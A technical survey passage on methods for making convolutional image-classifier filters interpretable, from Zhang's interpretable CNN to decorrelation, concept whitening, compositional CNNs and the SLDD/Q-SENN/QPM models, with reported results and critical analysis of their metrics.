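In the full design, all filters in the original top convolutional layer get the filter loss and the mask. A second layer of the same kind is added above it, with 512 filters in the VGG networks and 256 in AlexNet. The lower layers start with weights from a network trained on ImageNet, while the new layer and the fully connected layers start from scratch. Training then adjusts all the weights.

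### Results on animals

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG-16 and the smaller VGG-M and VGG-S. They used three image datasets: VOC Part, which outlines the body parts of six kinds of animal; images of 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet's detection challenge; and CUB200-2011, about 11,800 photographs of birds, which they treated as a single class. For most tests, they trained a separate network for each kind of animal to distinguish cropped pictures of it from other images. They also trained networks to distinguish among all six kinds in VOC Part or all 30 from ImageNet.

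These are the results for VOC Part, with the standard network first and the interpretable CNN second. The first three columns are averages for the networks trained on one animal each.

| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy, one animal (%) | Accuracy, six animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 | not tested |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 | 81.93 → 88.03 |
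| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 | 78.15 → 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 | 89.71 → 91.60 |

In VGG-16, a filter overlapped its best part in 77% of the images that contained the part, up from about half. The fall in location instability means that, on an image with a 500-pixel diagonal, the distance between peak and landmark varied by about 48 pixels instead of 70. On the bird photographs, VGG-16's location instability fell from 0.137 to 0.076. Part interpretability rose from 0.534 to 0.900 for dogs in VGG-16, but fell from 0.287 to 0.251 for sheep in VGG-S.

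For single animals, accuracy fell in all four architectures. VGG-16's error rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. With six animals, accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filters with clear meanings early in training make later learning easier, but they did not test this. The extra layer could also explain the gain, since the standard networks in the comparison do not have it.

They also report an improvement for VGG-M on 30 animals, from 96.73% to 97.99%. Each figure is the average accuracy over 30 yes-or-no questions, one for each animal. The standard network was barely better than a network that always answered "no", which would score 29 out of 30, or 96.67%.

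*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* adds a test of how well single filters separate birds from random images, using a threshold on each filter's highest activation. In VGG-16, the interpretable filters had an average accuracy of 82.4%, against 72.1% for standard filters. The test used the threshold that worked best for each filter, so both figures are somewhat inflated.

The same paper reports the labels its authors gave to the filters of six networks, one network for each VOC Part animal. This table groups those labels. "Head" includes eyes, ears, horns, nose and mouth.

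| Animal | Head | Torso | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 19% | 37% | 44% |
| Cat | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Cow | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Dog | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Horse | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Sheep | 44% | 52% | 4% |

The published shares are almost exactly multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the authors named 52 filters per network and left out most of the layer. Every label names a part, and there is no category for filters that could not be named. Because the authors designed the method, chose the labels and knew what the filters were meant to do, the labels are weak evidence that other people would understand the filters. Both versions of the paper say that the filters usually encode heads, which holds for cats and, less strongly, for cows, but three quarters of the horse filters were for the torso.

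Finally, the authors tested how easily small, deliberate changes to an image could fool the networks. On bird photographs, the average change needed was smaller for the interpretable CNN in all three architectures tested, by 20% in VGG-M, 13% in VGG-S and 4% in VGG-16. The change needed varied between images by much more than these differences. The authors suggest that the interpretable CNN is easier to fool because it relies on parts and ignores textures, which leaves it with less information to use.

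### Separating the loss from the mask

Some of these gains come from the mask or the extra layer. The journal version compares location instability in four kinds of network on VOC Part, each trained on one animal at a time:

| Network | Standard | Extra ordinary layer | Mask, no filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
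| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The filter loss contributes almost nothing here, and VGG-16 does slightly better without it. The extra layer helps a little on VOC Part and much more on the bird photographs. On the bird photographs, VGG-16's instability falls from 0.137 to 0.097 with an ordinary extra layer and to 0.076 in the full interpretable CNN, so the extra layer accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

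Measurements in the lower of the two interpretable layers give a different picture. These are for VGG-16:

| Images | Standard | Mask, no filter loss | Mask and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC Part, six animals | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| 30 animals | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.118 |

Here the improvement is smaller, and the loss accounts for more than half of it. The position of the two layers probably explains the difference. Location instability depends only on where the peak is, and a mask does not move the peak of the map it is applied to. The lower layer's mask can therefore affect that layer's score only by changing what the filters learn. The upper layer receives maps that the lower mask has reduced to one compact peak each, so its peaks can occur in far fewer places.

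Semantic purity gives the clearest evidence that the loss changes the filters, because it uses the maps before masking. On VOC Part, adding the loss to the mask raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M, and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. But purity is close to what the loss rewards, and even with the loss, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 lay outside the area that the mask keeps.

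The loss also made filters more selective for their class. In VGG-16 networks trained on the six animals with separate yes-or-no outputs, the average peak activation was 948.9 on a filter's own class and 81.5 on the others, a ratio of about 12. With the mask alone, the averages were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. When the networks were trained to choose one of the six animals instead, adding the loss raised the ratio from 11 to 21. In VGG-S, the gain was small with either type of output. The large increase in activations fits the observation that the filter loss rewards larger responses, whatever causes them.

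The gains in part interpretability are the most impressive and the hardest to attribute. The papers report this measure only for the standard network and the complete interpretable CNN, and they compute it after masking. Suppose a head covers 60 pixels, and a filter's active region covers 15 of them plus 40 pixels on the legs. The union is 100 pixels and the IoU is 0.15, so the filter fails the 0.2 threshold. If the mask removes the response on the legs, the union shrinks to 60 pixels, the IoU rises to 0.25, and the filter passes with the same weights. It is unknown how much of the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 comes from masking alone.

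The mask may also be responsible for much of the lost accuracy. For single animals, apparently on VOC Part, networks with the mask alone reached 93.98% in AlexNet, 93.13% in VGG-M and 93.83% in VGG-S. All three are well below the accuracy of the standard networks, and adding the filter loss left accuracy about the same or improved it. VGG-16 was the exception, reaching 97.02% with the mask alone and 95.39% with both the mask and the filter loss.

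None of these comparisons includes a network with the filter loss but no mask, so they show what the loss adds to a masked network but not what it would do by itself.

### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that each image contains a single object. A photograph of two cats should produce two peaks in a filter for heads, like the two corners of the 3×3 example, but the loss weakens one correct response and the mask removes it. The same problem arises within one animal, because it has two eyes and several legs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the left and right eye can have separate filters because their surroundings are mirror images. They also assume that a shape repeated across an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, which is less convincing for legs. Cropping the pictures around one animal avoided most of these problems in their single-animal tests.

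The second assumption is that classes do not share parts. The journal version gives the eyes of dogs and cats as an example of similar parts that can be told apart by their surroundings. If a filter responds to both, training assigns it to one animal and suppresses its response to the other. The network then needs separate filters for similar features. A layer of 512 filters has about 85 per class with six classes, 17 with 30, fewer than three with 200, and about one for every two classes with ImageNet's 1,000. The authors list this as a drawback because too few filters per class would lower accuracy, and preventing that would require a much wider layer.

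The method does not suit textures. A filter for fur or stripes should respond over much of the animal, but the loss penalizes any response outside the area around the peak. The first version of the paper proposed filters for textures and for shared parts as future work.

Residual networks pose a further difficulty because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so a single feature map can mix the patterns of different filters. Zhang and colleagues left these networks out of their experiments, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, describe the filter loss as incompatible with them. Such networks can still be trained with it, however. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, which shares an author with the original work and criticises it for learning only small, ball-shaped parts, reports the accuracy of interpretable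 CNNs built on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have skip connections or similar ones. For single animals on VOC Part, accuracy fell from 97.77% to 93.30% in ResNet-18, a larger drop than the 3.3 points in VGG-16, and from 98.29% to 96.55% in DenseNet-121.

### Independent tests and later uses

An independent test gave much worse results. *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) compared the interpretable CNN with several other methods, all built on VGG-16. On the six animals of VOC Part, the interpretable CNN reached 72.4% accuracy, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 91.6%. The method closest to a standard network, which only replaces the fully connected layers with averaging, reached 89.6%. On photographs of 37 bird families, the interpretable CNN reached 78.4% and the simpler network 85.8%. Training the interpretable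 CNN did not converge on 200 bird species or 102 types of flower. Wickramanayake and colleagues attribute this to the large number of classes, which is consistent with the shortage of filters per class.

They had less reason to tune the interpretable CNN carefully because they were comparing it with their own method, and differences in image preparation may also have contributed to the gap. But a gap of 19 points on the same six animals suggests that the original gain in accuracy is not easy to reproduce.

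The same study examined the filters with two measures, homogeneity and singleness. Homogeneity is the share of a filter's active images in which it covers the part it covers most often. Singleness measures whether a filter covers only one part at a time. Each image scores 1 if the active region touches one part, 1/2 if it touches two and 1/3 if it touches three, and the scores are averaged over images. On the bird families, singleness for the interpretable CNN and the other existing methods peaked at around 0.70. A filter that touched one part in 40% of images and two parts in the rest would have that score. One example filter covered pieces of the head, neck and back, with a homogeneity of 0.63 and a singleness of 0.73. Singleness falls whenever the active region covers a marked point on a second part, whereas part interpretability falls only if the extra area brings the IoU down to 0.2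 or less.

*Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a review by the same group, illustrates the single-object problem with a photograph of two cats, in which a filter of the interpretable CNN responded to only one cat's chest.

Other explanation methods also build on the filter loss. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained networks with it, labeled each filter with a part name, and calculated how much each part contributed to a prediction. Having a single peak per map simplifies this calculation because one number can represent the whole map. The method then groups images for which the network relies on similar filters and arranges the groups in a tree, from broad to specific. For example, a head filter might contribute 2.32% to the score for a bird and a foot filter 0.72%.

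The broad explanations were short but not very faithful. For VGG-16 on VOC Part, the coarsest level had 3.8 groups on average, and the filter contributions it gave overlapped with the actual ones by only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. At a finer level, with about 360 groups, the overlap was 0.67. A faithful account of the network's decisions therefore needed many groups, even with filters that roughly correspond to parts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that, without labelled parts, the filter loss makes filters represent parts only roughly, and that some filters respond to the wrong place in difficult images.

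*Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same templates and loss to a second network, which is trained to explain an existing one. The original classifier isn't retrained, so it loses no accuracy, but its filters stay mixed. The explanation is also only as good as the second network's match to the first.

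## Different filters for different things

The filter loss scores each filter separately, so it does not stop all the filters in a layer from learning the same part. In the interpretable CNN for cats, 90% of the named filters represented the head. Other methods add a penalty that compares filters with each other. These penalties define "different" in various ways, and most allow two filters to count as different even if each responds to several unrelated things.

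### Decorrelated responses

The simplest demand is that the responses of two filters should not rise and fall together. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a penalty of this kind called DeCov. As the title indicates, they wanted to reduce overfitting, not to make units interpretable. For a batch of $N$ images, let $h_i^n$ be the activation of unit $i$ on image $n$, and $\mu_i$ its average. The covariance of units $i$ and $j$ is

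$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_i^n - \mu_i)(h_j^n - \mu_j)$$

and the penalty adds up the squared covariances of all pairs:

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert C \rVert_F^2 - \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C) \rVert_2^2\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The subtraction removes each unit's own variance, so a unit can respond strongly to some images and weakly to others without increasing the penalty. The penalty is zero if every pair of units is uncorrelated.

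Uncorrelated units can still be polysemantic. In this example, unit $a$ responds to heads and unit $b$ to wheels, and the last two columns contain the same responses turned by 45 degrees:

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Wheel only | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |

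All four columns have a variance of 1. The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is zero, and so is the covariance of the two mixtures, although each mixture depends on both heads and wheels. In general, if $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the covariance of the mixtures is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}\right) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b)-\operatorname{Var}(a)}{2}$$

The covariance is zero whenever the variances are equal. Applying ReLU turns the −1.41 into 0, which leaves a unit for "wheel without a head", but the covariance is still zero.

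When the variances are unequal, DeCov's penalty is lower for the original pair than for a rotated one. But a unit's variance depends on the scale of its weights, which the next layer can compensate for, so this difference has little to do with what the units mean. The choice of rotation matters a great deal to a person interpreting the units. When Bau and colleagues rotated one layer of AlexNet, they lost 80% of its unique detectors. A later section discusses a theorem about disentanglement without labels that extends the argument beyond rotations.

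Decorrelation can even favour filters that mix features, because things occur together. Suppose two photographs show a cat's head and legs and two show neither. A filter that responds only to heads and one that responds only to legs both give 2, 2, 0, 0, so their covariance is 1 and the penalty is 1. If one filter responds to heads and legs together and the other never activates, the penalty is zero.

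Orthogonality penalties apply a similar idea to the weights. If each row of a matrix $W$ holds one filter's weights, a common form is

$$P = \lVert WW^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

which is zero if all the filters have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this, and so do (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so this penalty can't choose between rotations either. Nor do orthogonal weights guarantee different responses. If the two inputs are always equal, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output on every image.

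### Fixing the rotation with labelled examples

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use labelled examples to choose the rotation. Their module replaces a normalisation layer, so this is a structural change and not a penalty. It first whitens the layer's output, which means that it centres the responses, removes their correlations and gives each one a variance of 1:

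$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the responses $z$. Any rotation of a whitened output is also white, so the module is free to pick one. For each concept $j$, it takes a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example images and looks for a direction $q_j$ along which they have a high average response:

$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{\top}\psi(x) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{\top}Q = I$$

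The columns of $Q$ are the directions $q_j$, and the constraint keeps them at right angles to each other. Training alternates between improving the classification and updating the rotation.

For example, the two mixtures in the table already have a variance of 1 and no correlation, so whitening only subtracts their means, 1.41 and 0. The images with a head are then at (0, −1.41) and (1.41, 0), with an average of (0.71, −0.71). A unit that projects the responses onto this direction computes $a-1$, the original head response minus its mean. The images with a wheel have an average of (0.71, 0.71), which recovers $b$ in the same way. The two directions are perpendicular, so the module can use both.

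Chen and colleagues started from networks already trained to recognise scenes and needed only about one more pass through the data. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original networks. A concept's axis generally separated images of that concept from others more cleanly than single filters in a standard network did. In early layers, the axes mostly picked up colours and textures that go with a concept, because those layers cannot yet represent whole objects.

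The method needs examples of every concept it is meant to name. With 512 units and ten concepts, 502 axes are left unassigned, and training can rotate those among themselves as before. The method also has trouble with concepts that usually appear together. If most photographs with a head also show legs, the two averages point in similar directions, and the module has to move at least one axis away from its concept to keep the axes at right angles.

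### Groups of similar filters

The compositional CNN, which Shen, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), needs no labels for parts or concepts. It divides a layer's filters into $K$ groups and aims for feature maps that are nearly the same within a group but differ between groups. A person would then have to name only the groups, usually 5 or 16 of them.

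The similarity of two filters is their correlation plus one:

$$s_{ij} = \rho_{ij} + 1$$

The correlation $\rho_{ij}$ compares the two feature maps location by location across the training images, so $s_{ij}$ is 2 for identical filters, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 0 for exact opposites. Because correlation ignores scale, shrinking a filter's weights doesn't improve the loss, unlike with a penalty on the sum of activations. Let $S_k^{\text{in}}$ be the sum of the similarities over all pairs within group $k$, and $S_k^{\text{out}}$ the sum over all pairs that link a filter in the group to one outside it. The loss divides each group's inner similarity by its total similarity:

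$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_k \frac{S_k^{\text{in}}}{S_k^{\text{in}}+S_k^{\text{out}}}$$

If four filters form two groups of two identical filters, each group contains four pairs, counting both orders and each filter with itself. The similarities of these four pairs add up to 8. Four more pairs link the group to the other one.

| Relation between the groups | Within | Across | Ratio per group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
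| Identical | 8 | 8 | 8/16 | −1 |
| Uncorrelated | 8 | 4 | 8/12 | −1.33 |
| Opposed | 8 | 0 | 8/8 | −2 |

Making the groups uncorrelated improves the loss by 0.33, and making them opposites improves it by another 0.67, so the loss rewards opposition as well as independence. Two filters are opposed if one is above its average at a location exactly when the other is below its own, as with a filter for the animal and one for the background. Such a pair scores better than a head filter and a wheel filter whose responses are uncorrelated.

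This effect is weaker with more groups, because they cannot all be opposites of one another. With five groups, the average correlation between groups cannot fall below −0.25. If the groups are the same size, the filters within each group are identical, and every pair of groups has the same correlation, the loss is $-2K/(K+1)$ for $K$ uncorrelated groups and −2 for groups that are as opposed as possible. The loss for uncorrelated groups is therefore −1.67 with five groups and −1.88 with sixteen.

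The loss does not measure what the filters' responses mean. If all the filters in a group respond identically, to heads in some images and to wheels in others, the group still gets the best possible score. Shen and colleagues argue that filters in a group verify each other's patterns, which makes the patterns more stable. But agreement shows only that the filters respond alike, and they can all respond to the same mix of parts.

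#### Training the groups

Training has to find both the weights and the groups, and it alternates between them. After each pass through the training images, it holds the weights fixed and regroups the filters. With fixed weights, the loss can be rewritten as

$$\text{Loss} = -K + \sum_k \frac{S_k^{\text{out}}}{S_k^{\text{in}}+S_k^{\text{out}}}$$

Since $K$ is constant, only the sum matters. This sum is the objective of spectral clustering, an established method that treats the filters as points joined by links of strength $s_{ij}$ and looks for groups with weak links between them. The next pass trains the weights with the new groups.

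For networks that distinguish several classes, a second loss encourages each group to respond to only a few of them. It has the same form but compares images instead of filters. If $z^{(p)}$ lists the average activation of each group on image $p$, the similarity of two images is $s_{pq} = z^{(p)\top} z^{(q)}$, and

$$L^{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{p,q \in I_c} s_{pq}}{\sum_{p \in I_c,\; q \in I} s_{pq}}$$

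where $I_c$ contains the images of class $c$, and $I$ contains all images. With one image of a cat and one of a car, and group activations of (2, 0) and (0, 2), the loss is −2. If both groups respond to both images, with activations of (2, 1) and (1, 2), each class has a ratio of 5/9 and the loss is −1.11.

#### What its two measures show

Shen and colleagues evaluated the filters with measures of inconsistency and diversity. Inconsistency is the entropy of where a filter's active pixels fall:

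$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of active pixels, over all test images, that lie on the labelled region $j$. A filter with 80% on the head and 20% on the torso scores 0.50, using natural logarithms. One spread evenly over four regions scores 1.39.

The regions are coarse. For a cat, they are the head, the torso with the tail, the legs, and the background. A filter that responds to sky in one photograph and grass in the next gets a perfect score of zero because both are background. In the six-animal test, each class has only two regions, the animal and its background, so a filter that alternates between a cat's head and its paws also scores zero.

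Diversity is the share of an image's pixels that lie in the active regions of at least 20% of the filters. It measures how much of the image the filters cover, not how much they differ from each other. Diversity would be 1 if all the filters were identical and covered the whole image. It would be 0 if ten equal groups of filters each covered a different tenth of the image, because only 10% of the filters would cover any given pixel.

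Raising the activation threshold shrinks the active regions, which changes both inconsistency and diversity, so Shen and colleagues plotted one against the other. At the same diversity, the compositional CNN had lower inconsistency than both the standard network and the interpretable CNN. The interpretable CNN could not always reach high diversity because the active regions of its filters are small. The standard networks did little better than a baseline made by shuffling feature maps between images. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, found many nameable filters in ordinary networks. One likely reason for the difference is that Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations, whereas covering a large part of an image requires a much lower threshold.

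Accuracy fell slightly in most cases. These results are for the VOC Part animals, in percent, with the standard network first:

| Network | One animal | Six animals |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 → 96.29 | 87.51 → 86.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 → 97.12 | 89.71 → 87.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 → 96.90 | not tested |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 → 97.30 | not tested |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 → 97.52 | 91.28 → 91.75 |
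| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 → 98.14 | 93.48 → 92.66 |

For single animals, the compositional CNN was 1.0 to 3.6 points more accurate than the interpretable CNN in the three architectures where the two can be compared. For six animals, it was 4.1 points less accurate in VGG-16. The VGG-16 figures for the standard network and the interpretable CNN are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published earlier, so they probably come from there. The compositional VGG-16 also has batch normalisation, which makes the VGG-16 comparison less direct.

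The compositional CNN starts from the finished standard network, so it gets more training than that network. It also pads the edges of feature maps differently. Shen and colleagues did not test it with more than six animals, because each class would get very few filters. The next section covers another test of the compositional CNN, from the paper on a later method, PICNN.

### Different places in the same image

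A third approach compares where features respond within one image. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, introduced the feature diversity loss as part of a network they call the SLDD-Model, short for sparse low-dimensional decision. A feature here is a filter's feature map averaged to a single number, $f_l$. For each feature $l$ and location $(i,j)$, the loss first computes a weighted map:

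$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(m^l_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(m^l_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_l}{\max f}\cdot\frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\lVert w_{\hat c}\rVert_2}$$

The first factor is a softmax, which turns the feature map $m^l$ into shares that add up to one. The second is the strength of the feature relative to the strongest feature in the image. The third is its weight for the predicted class $\hat c$, relative to the other weights for that class. The loss then takes the largest value at each location and adds these up:

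$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

If two features peak in the same place, only the larger one counts there. Suppose a map has two cells, each of two features has 90% of its softmax in one cell, and both features have the same weight for the class.

| Strength of the second feature | Peaks in the same cell | Peaks in different cells |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | −0.71 | −1.27 |
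| One fifth of the first | −0.71 | −0.76 |

Moving the second feature to the other cell improves the loss by 0.57 if the feature is strong, but by only 0.06 if it is weak. The penalty therefore acts mainly on features that are present in the image and matter for the prediction.

The loss separates features by location, which is an imperfect stand-in for meaning. It discourages having separate features for the colour and the shape of a bird's bill, because both are in the same place. Features for the left and right wing satisfy it even if they detect the same pattern, because the wings are in different places. The loss also doesn't compare a feature's responses across images. If one feature responds to the head in one photograph and the wing in the next, while a second does the reverse, both photographs still get the best possible score.

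#### A final layer with few features

The SLDD-Model combines this loss with a much smaller final layer. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and uses all of them for every class. The method trains such a network with the diversity loss, selects 50 of its features, and fits a final layer that uses an average of five per class. It then freezes this layer and trains the rest of the network to fit it. The choice of five follows an old estimate in psychology that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

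With 50 features and five assigned to each of 200 bird species, each feature serves 20 species on average. This keeps features from becoming detectors for a single species, but it also means each feature has to respond to all its species, whether or not they have something in common. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the average is 100 classes per feature.

The last stage of training changes the features greatly. On ImageNet, accuracy with the small final layer rose from 44.8% to 72.8% during this stage, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. On the 200 bird species, accuracy after this stage was 84.0%, compared with 86.6% for a network with a full final layer.

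#### The test against rival losses

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared their loss with the mutual-channel loss, which assigns a group of features to each class and reduces the overlap within the group, and the feature redundancy loss, which reduces the overlap between the most used features. All the networks compared are ResNet-50s with 50 features. Diversity@5 applies a softmax to the feature maps of the five features with the largest weights for the predicted class, takes the largest value at each location, adds these values up, and divides by five.

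| Loss | Birds, accuracy | Birds, diversity@5 | Aircraft, accuracy | Aircraft, diversity@5 | Cars, accuracy | Cars, diversity@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 46.5 | 88.1 | 44.0 | 91.1 | 43.7 |
| Feature diversity | 84.0 | 72.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 92.0 | 74.8 |
| Mutual-channel | 82.8 | 52.3 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 90.7 | 49.5 |
| Feature redundancy | 82.6 | 46.3 | 88.2 | 43.1 | 90.9 | 41.7 |

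The large gain in diversity@5 is expected because the loss is a weighted version of the same formula. The accuracy gain of 0.6 to 2.0 points is more informative, and neither rival method produces a clear gain.

The loss improved accuracy on the birds only when its formula included both the factor for the feature's strength and the class weights. Without the strength factor, diversity@5 was just as high, at 73.3%, but accuracy was 83.4%, the same as with no diversity loss. Without the class weights, accuracy fell to 83.1%. To improve accuracy, the loss therefore has to concentrate on features that the image contains and the class uses, rather than just spread features over the image.

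Diversity@5 also depends on the scale of the activations, as *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, two features with the maps (2, 1) and (1, 2) have softmax shares of 0.73 and 0.27, which gives a diversity of 0.73. Multiplying all activations by ten raises the diversity to almost 1 without changing what the features respond to. *QPM* therefore divides each map by its average before applying the softmax. On this corrected measure, the SLDD-Model scores 88.2% for birds and a standard ResNet-50 scores 57.7%, so scale does not explain most of the improvement.

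To find out what the features mean, Norrenbrock and colleagues used the attributes that people had marked in the bird photographs, such as wing colour. Some features matched colours, some matched shapes such as a needle-like bill, and others matched no single attribute. In a network for aircraft, they identified one feature by hand as a detector for four-engine planes, but note that it could also respond to propellers. They state that one feature can correspond to several concepts.

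### Simpler links between features and classes

The next two models in this line keep the diversity loss and simplify the final layer. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) allows only three kinds of link between a feature and a class: positive, negative or none. It keeps the largest weights, five per class on average, and gives them all the same magnitude. If a feature has a weight of 3 for one species and 0.5 for another, strengthening it mainly helps the first, and training can turn it into a detector for that species. Equal weights reduce this incentive. Q-SENN also alternates several times between computing the final layer and retraining the features, which can remove links based on coincidences.

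One test used bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. Each species always had the same type of background in the training images, but the backgrounds in the test images were random. A standard ResNet-50 reached 39.4% accuracy, the SLDD-Model 64.1% and Q-SENN 67.3%. Using a small number of shared features evidently makes it harder for the network to rely on backgrounds.

Q-SENN also includes a score for how well features match the labelled attributes of birds. For each feature, the score uses the attribute with the largest difference in average activation between images with and without that attribute. It divides this difference by the feature's overall average activation, measured from its lowest value. The standard network scored 1.0, the SLDD-Model 1.9 and Q-SENN 2.2, while a network trained on the attributes scored 3.0.

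These values are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how common the attribute is. A perfect detector scores 2 for an attribute found in half of the images and 10 for one found in a tenth of them. Surprisingly, the three-valued links, which are the easiest to read, lowered the match between features and human descriptions. The score was 3.1 with repeated cycles and ordinary weights, and 1.7 with three-valued links and no repetition.

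Norrenbrock and colleagues also tried to label Q-SENN's features automatically with CLIP. For each feature, they ranked all 312 bird attributes by how well they matched it according to the human annotations. CLIP's top label ranked 43rd on average, compared with an expected 156.5 for random guessing. They write that experiments with people are still needed to measure interpretability.

#### QPM

QPM, the quadratic programming enhanced model of 2025, removes negative links. Each class has exactly five features, and its score is simply their sum. The method chooses the features and the links together, by solving an optimisation problem after the first stage of training:

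$$\max_{W,\,s}\;\; \sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; s^{\top}Rs \;+\; b^{\top}s$$

Here $s_d$ is 1 if the method selects feature $d$, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if it links the feature to class $c$. $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the feature and the class, and $b$ favours features with compact responses. The matrix $R$ penalizes selecting two similar features. The constraints fix the number of features in total and per class, and prevent two classes from having the same five features.

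QPM therefore encourages features to differ both during training, through the diversity loss, and during selection, through $R$. Adding $R$ reduced the average similarity between each feature and its closest match from 33.9% to 22.7%, and raised accuracy on birds from 84.6% to 85.0%. But $R$ counts two features as similar if they correlate with the same classes, so it would treat features for the beak and the wing of gulls as redundant, and head detectors for gulls and for sparrows as different.

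This table compares the three models under the same conditions, all with ResNet-50. The last column is the corrected diversity measure.

| Model | Links | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Diversity, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,048 per class | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 57.7 |
| SLDD-Model | about 5, any weight | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 88.2 |
| Q-SENN | about 5, plus or minus | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 93.3 |
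| QPM | exactly 5, all equal | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 90.1 |

Even with simpler links, QPM's accuracy is within 0.3 points of the standard network's on cars and within 1.9 on ImageNet. QPM also makes classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in one for the head. As expected, the network misclassified a Doberman as a Rottweiler when the head was out of view.

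Norrenbrock and colleagues measured, among other things, how general QPM's features are, but not whether the features match human concepts. On the bird dataset, the species that activates a feature most accounts for only 3% of its activation on average. This shows that features are not detectors for single species, but a feature that responds to 20 unrelated species for 20 different reasons would score just as well.

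The QPM paper acknowledges that QPM learns polysemantic features. It hypothesizes that a feature has one meaning among similar classes and several across the whole dataset. If so, the comparison of Rottweilers and Dobermans would still be sound, even though the head feature might mean something else for a cat. The paper's evidence, which it calls anecdotal, is a single feature that responds to the red eye of the bronzed cowbird. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same approach to features from large pretrained vision models.

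### Splitting the features afterwards

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many meanings each of QPM's features has. Its method leaves the trained network unchanged and processes each feature in four steps.

1. Collect the correctly classified training images of all classes linked to the feature.
2. Describe each image by the share of locations at which each filter in the lower layers is active, and compress this description to a single number that separates the classes well.
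3. Sort these numbers into clusters, using a statistical criterion (BIC) that accepts an extra cluster only if it improves the fit enough. Each cluster counts as one concept.
4. Link each class to the concepts that its images fall into.

With ResNet-50, the average feature had 2.58 concepts on birds, 2.38 on cars and 4.93 on ImageNet. The averages depend on the criterion (a less strict one gave 3.37 on birds), but they were above two in every configuration that Norrenbrock and colleagues tried. Features generally had more concepts when they served more classes, so the design that stops features from becoming class detectors probably also makes them more likely to take on several meanings.

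The clearest test used a combined dataset of birds and cars, which should share no concepts except perhaps colour. Many of QPM's features were still used for both, even though the network was trained with the diversity loss and had the simplest possible final layer. Of all pairs of classes linked to the same feature, 62% were two bird classes or two car classes, compared with about 50% for an even mixture. After the split, the figure was 100%, although the method wasn't told which classes were birds or cars.

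#### Whether the split is useful

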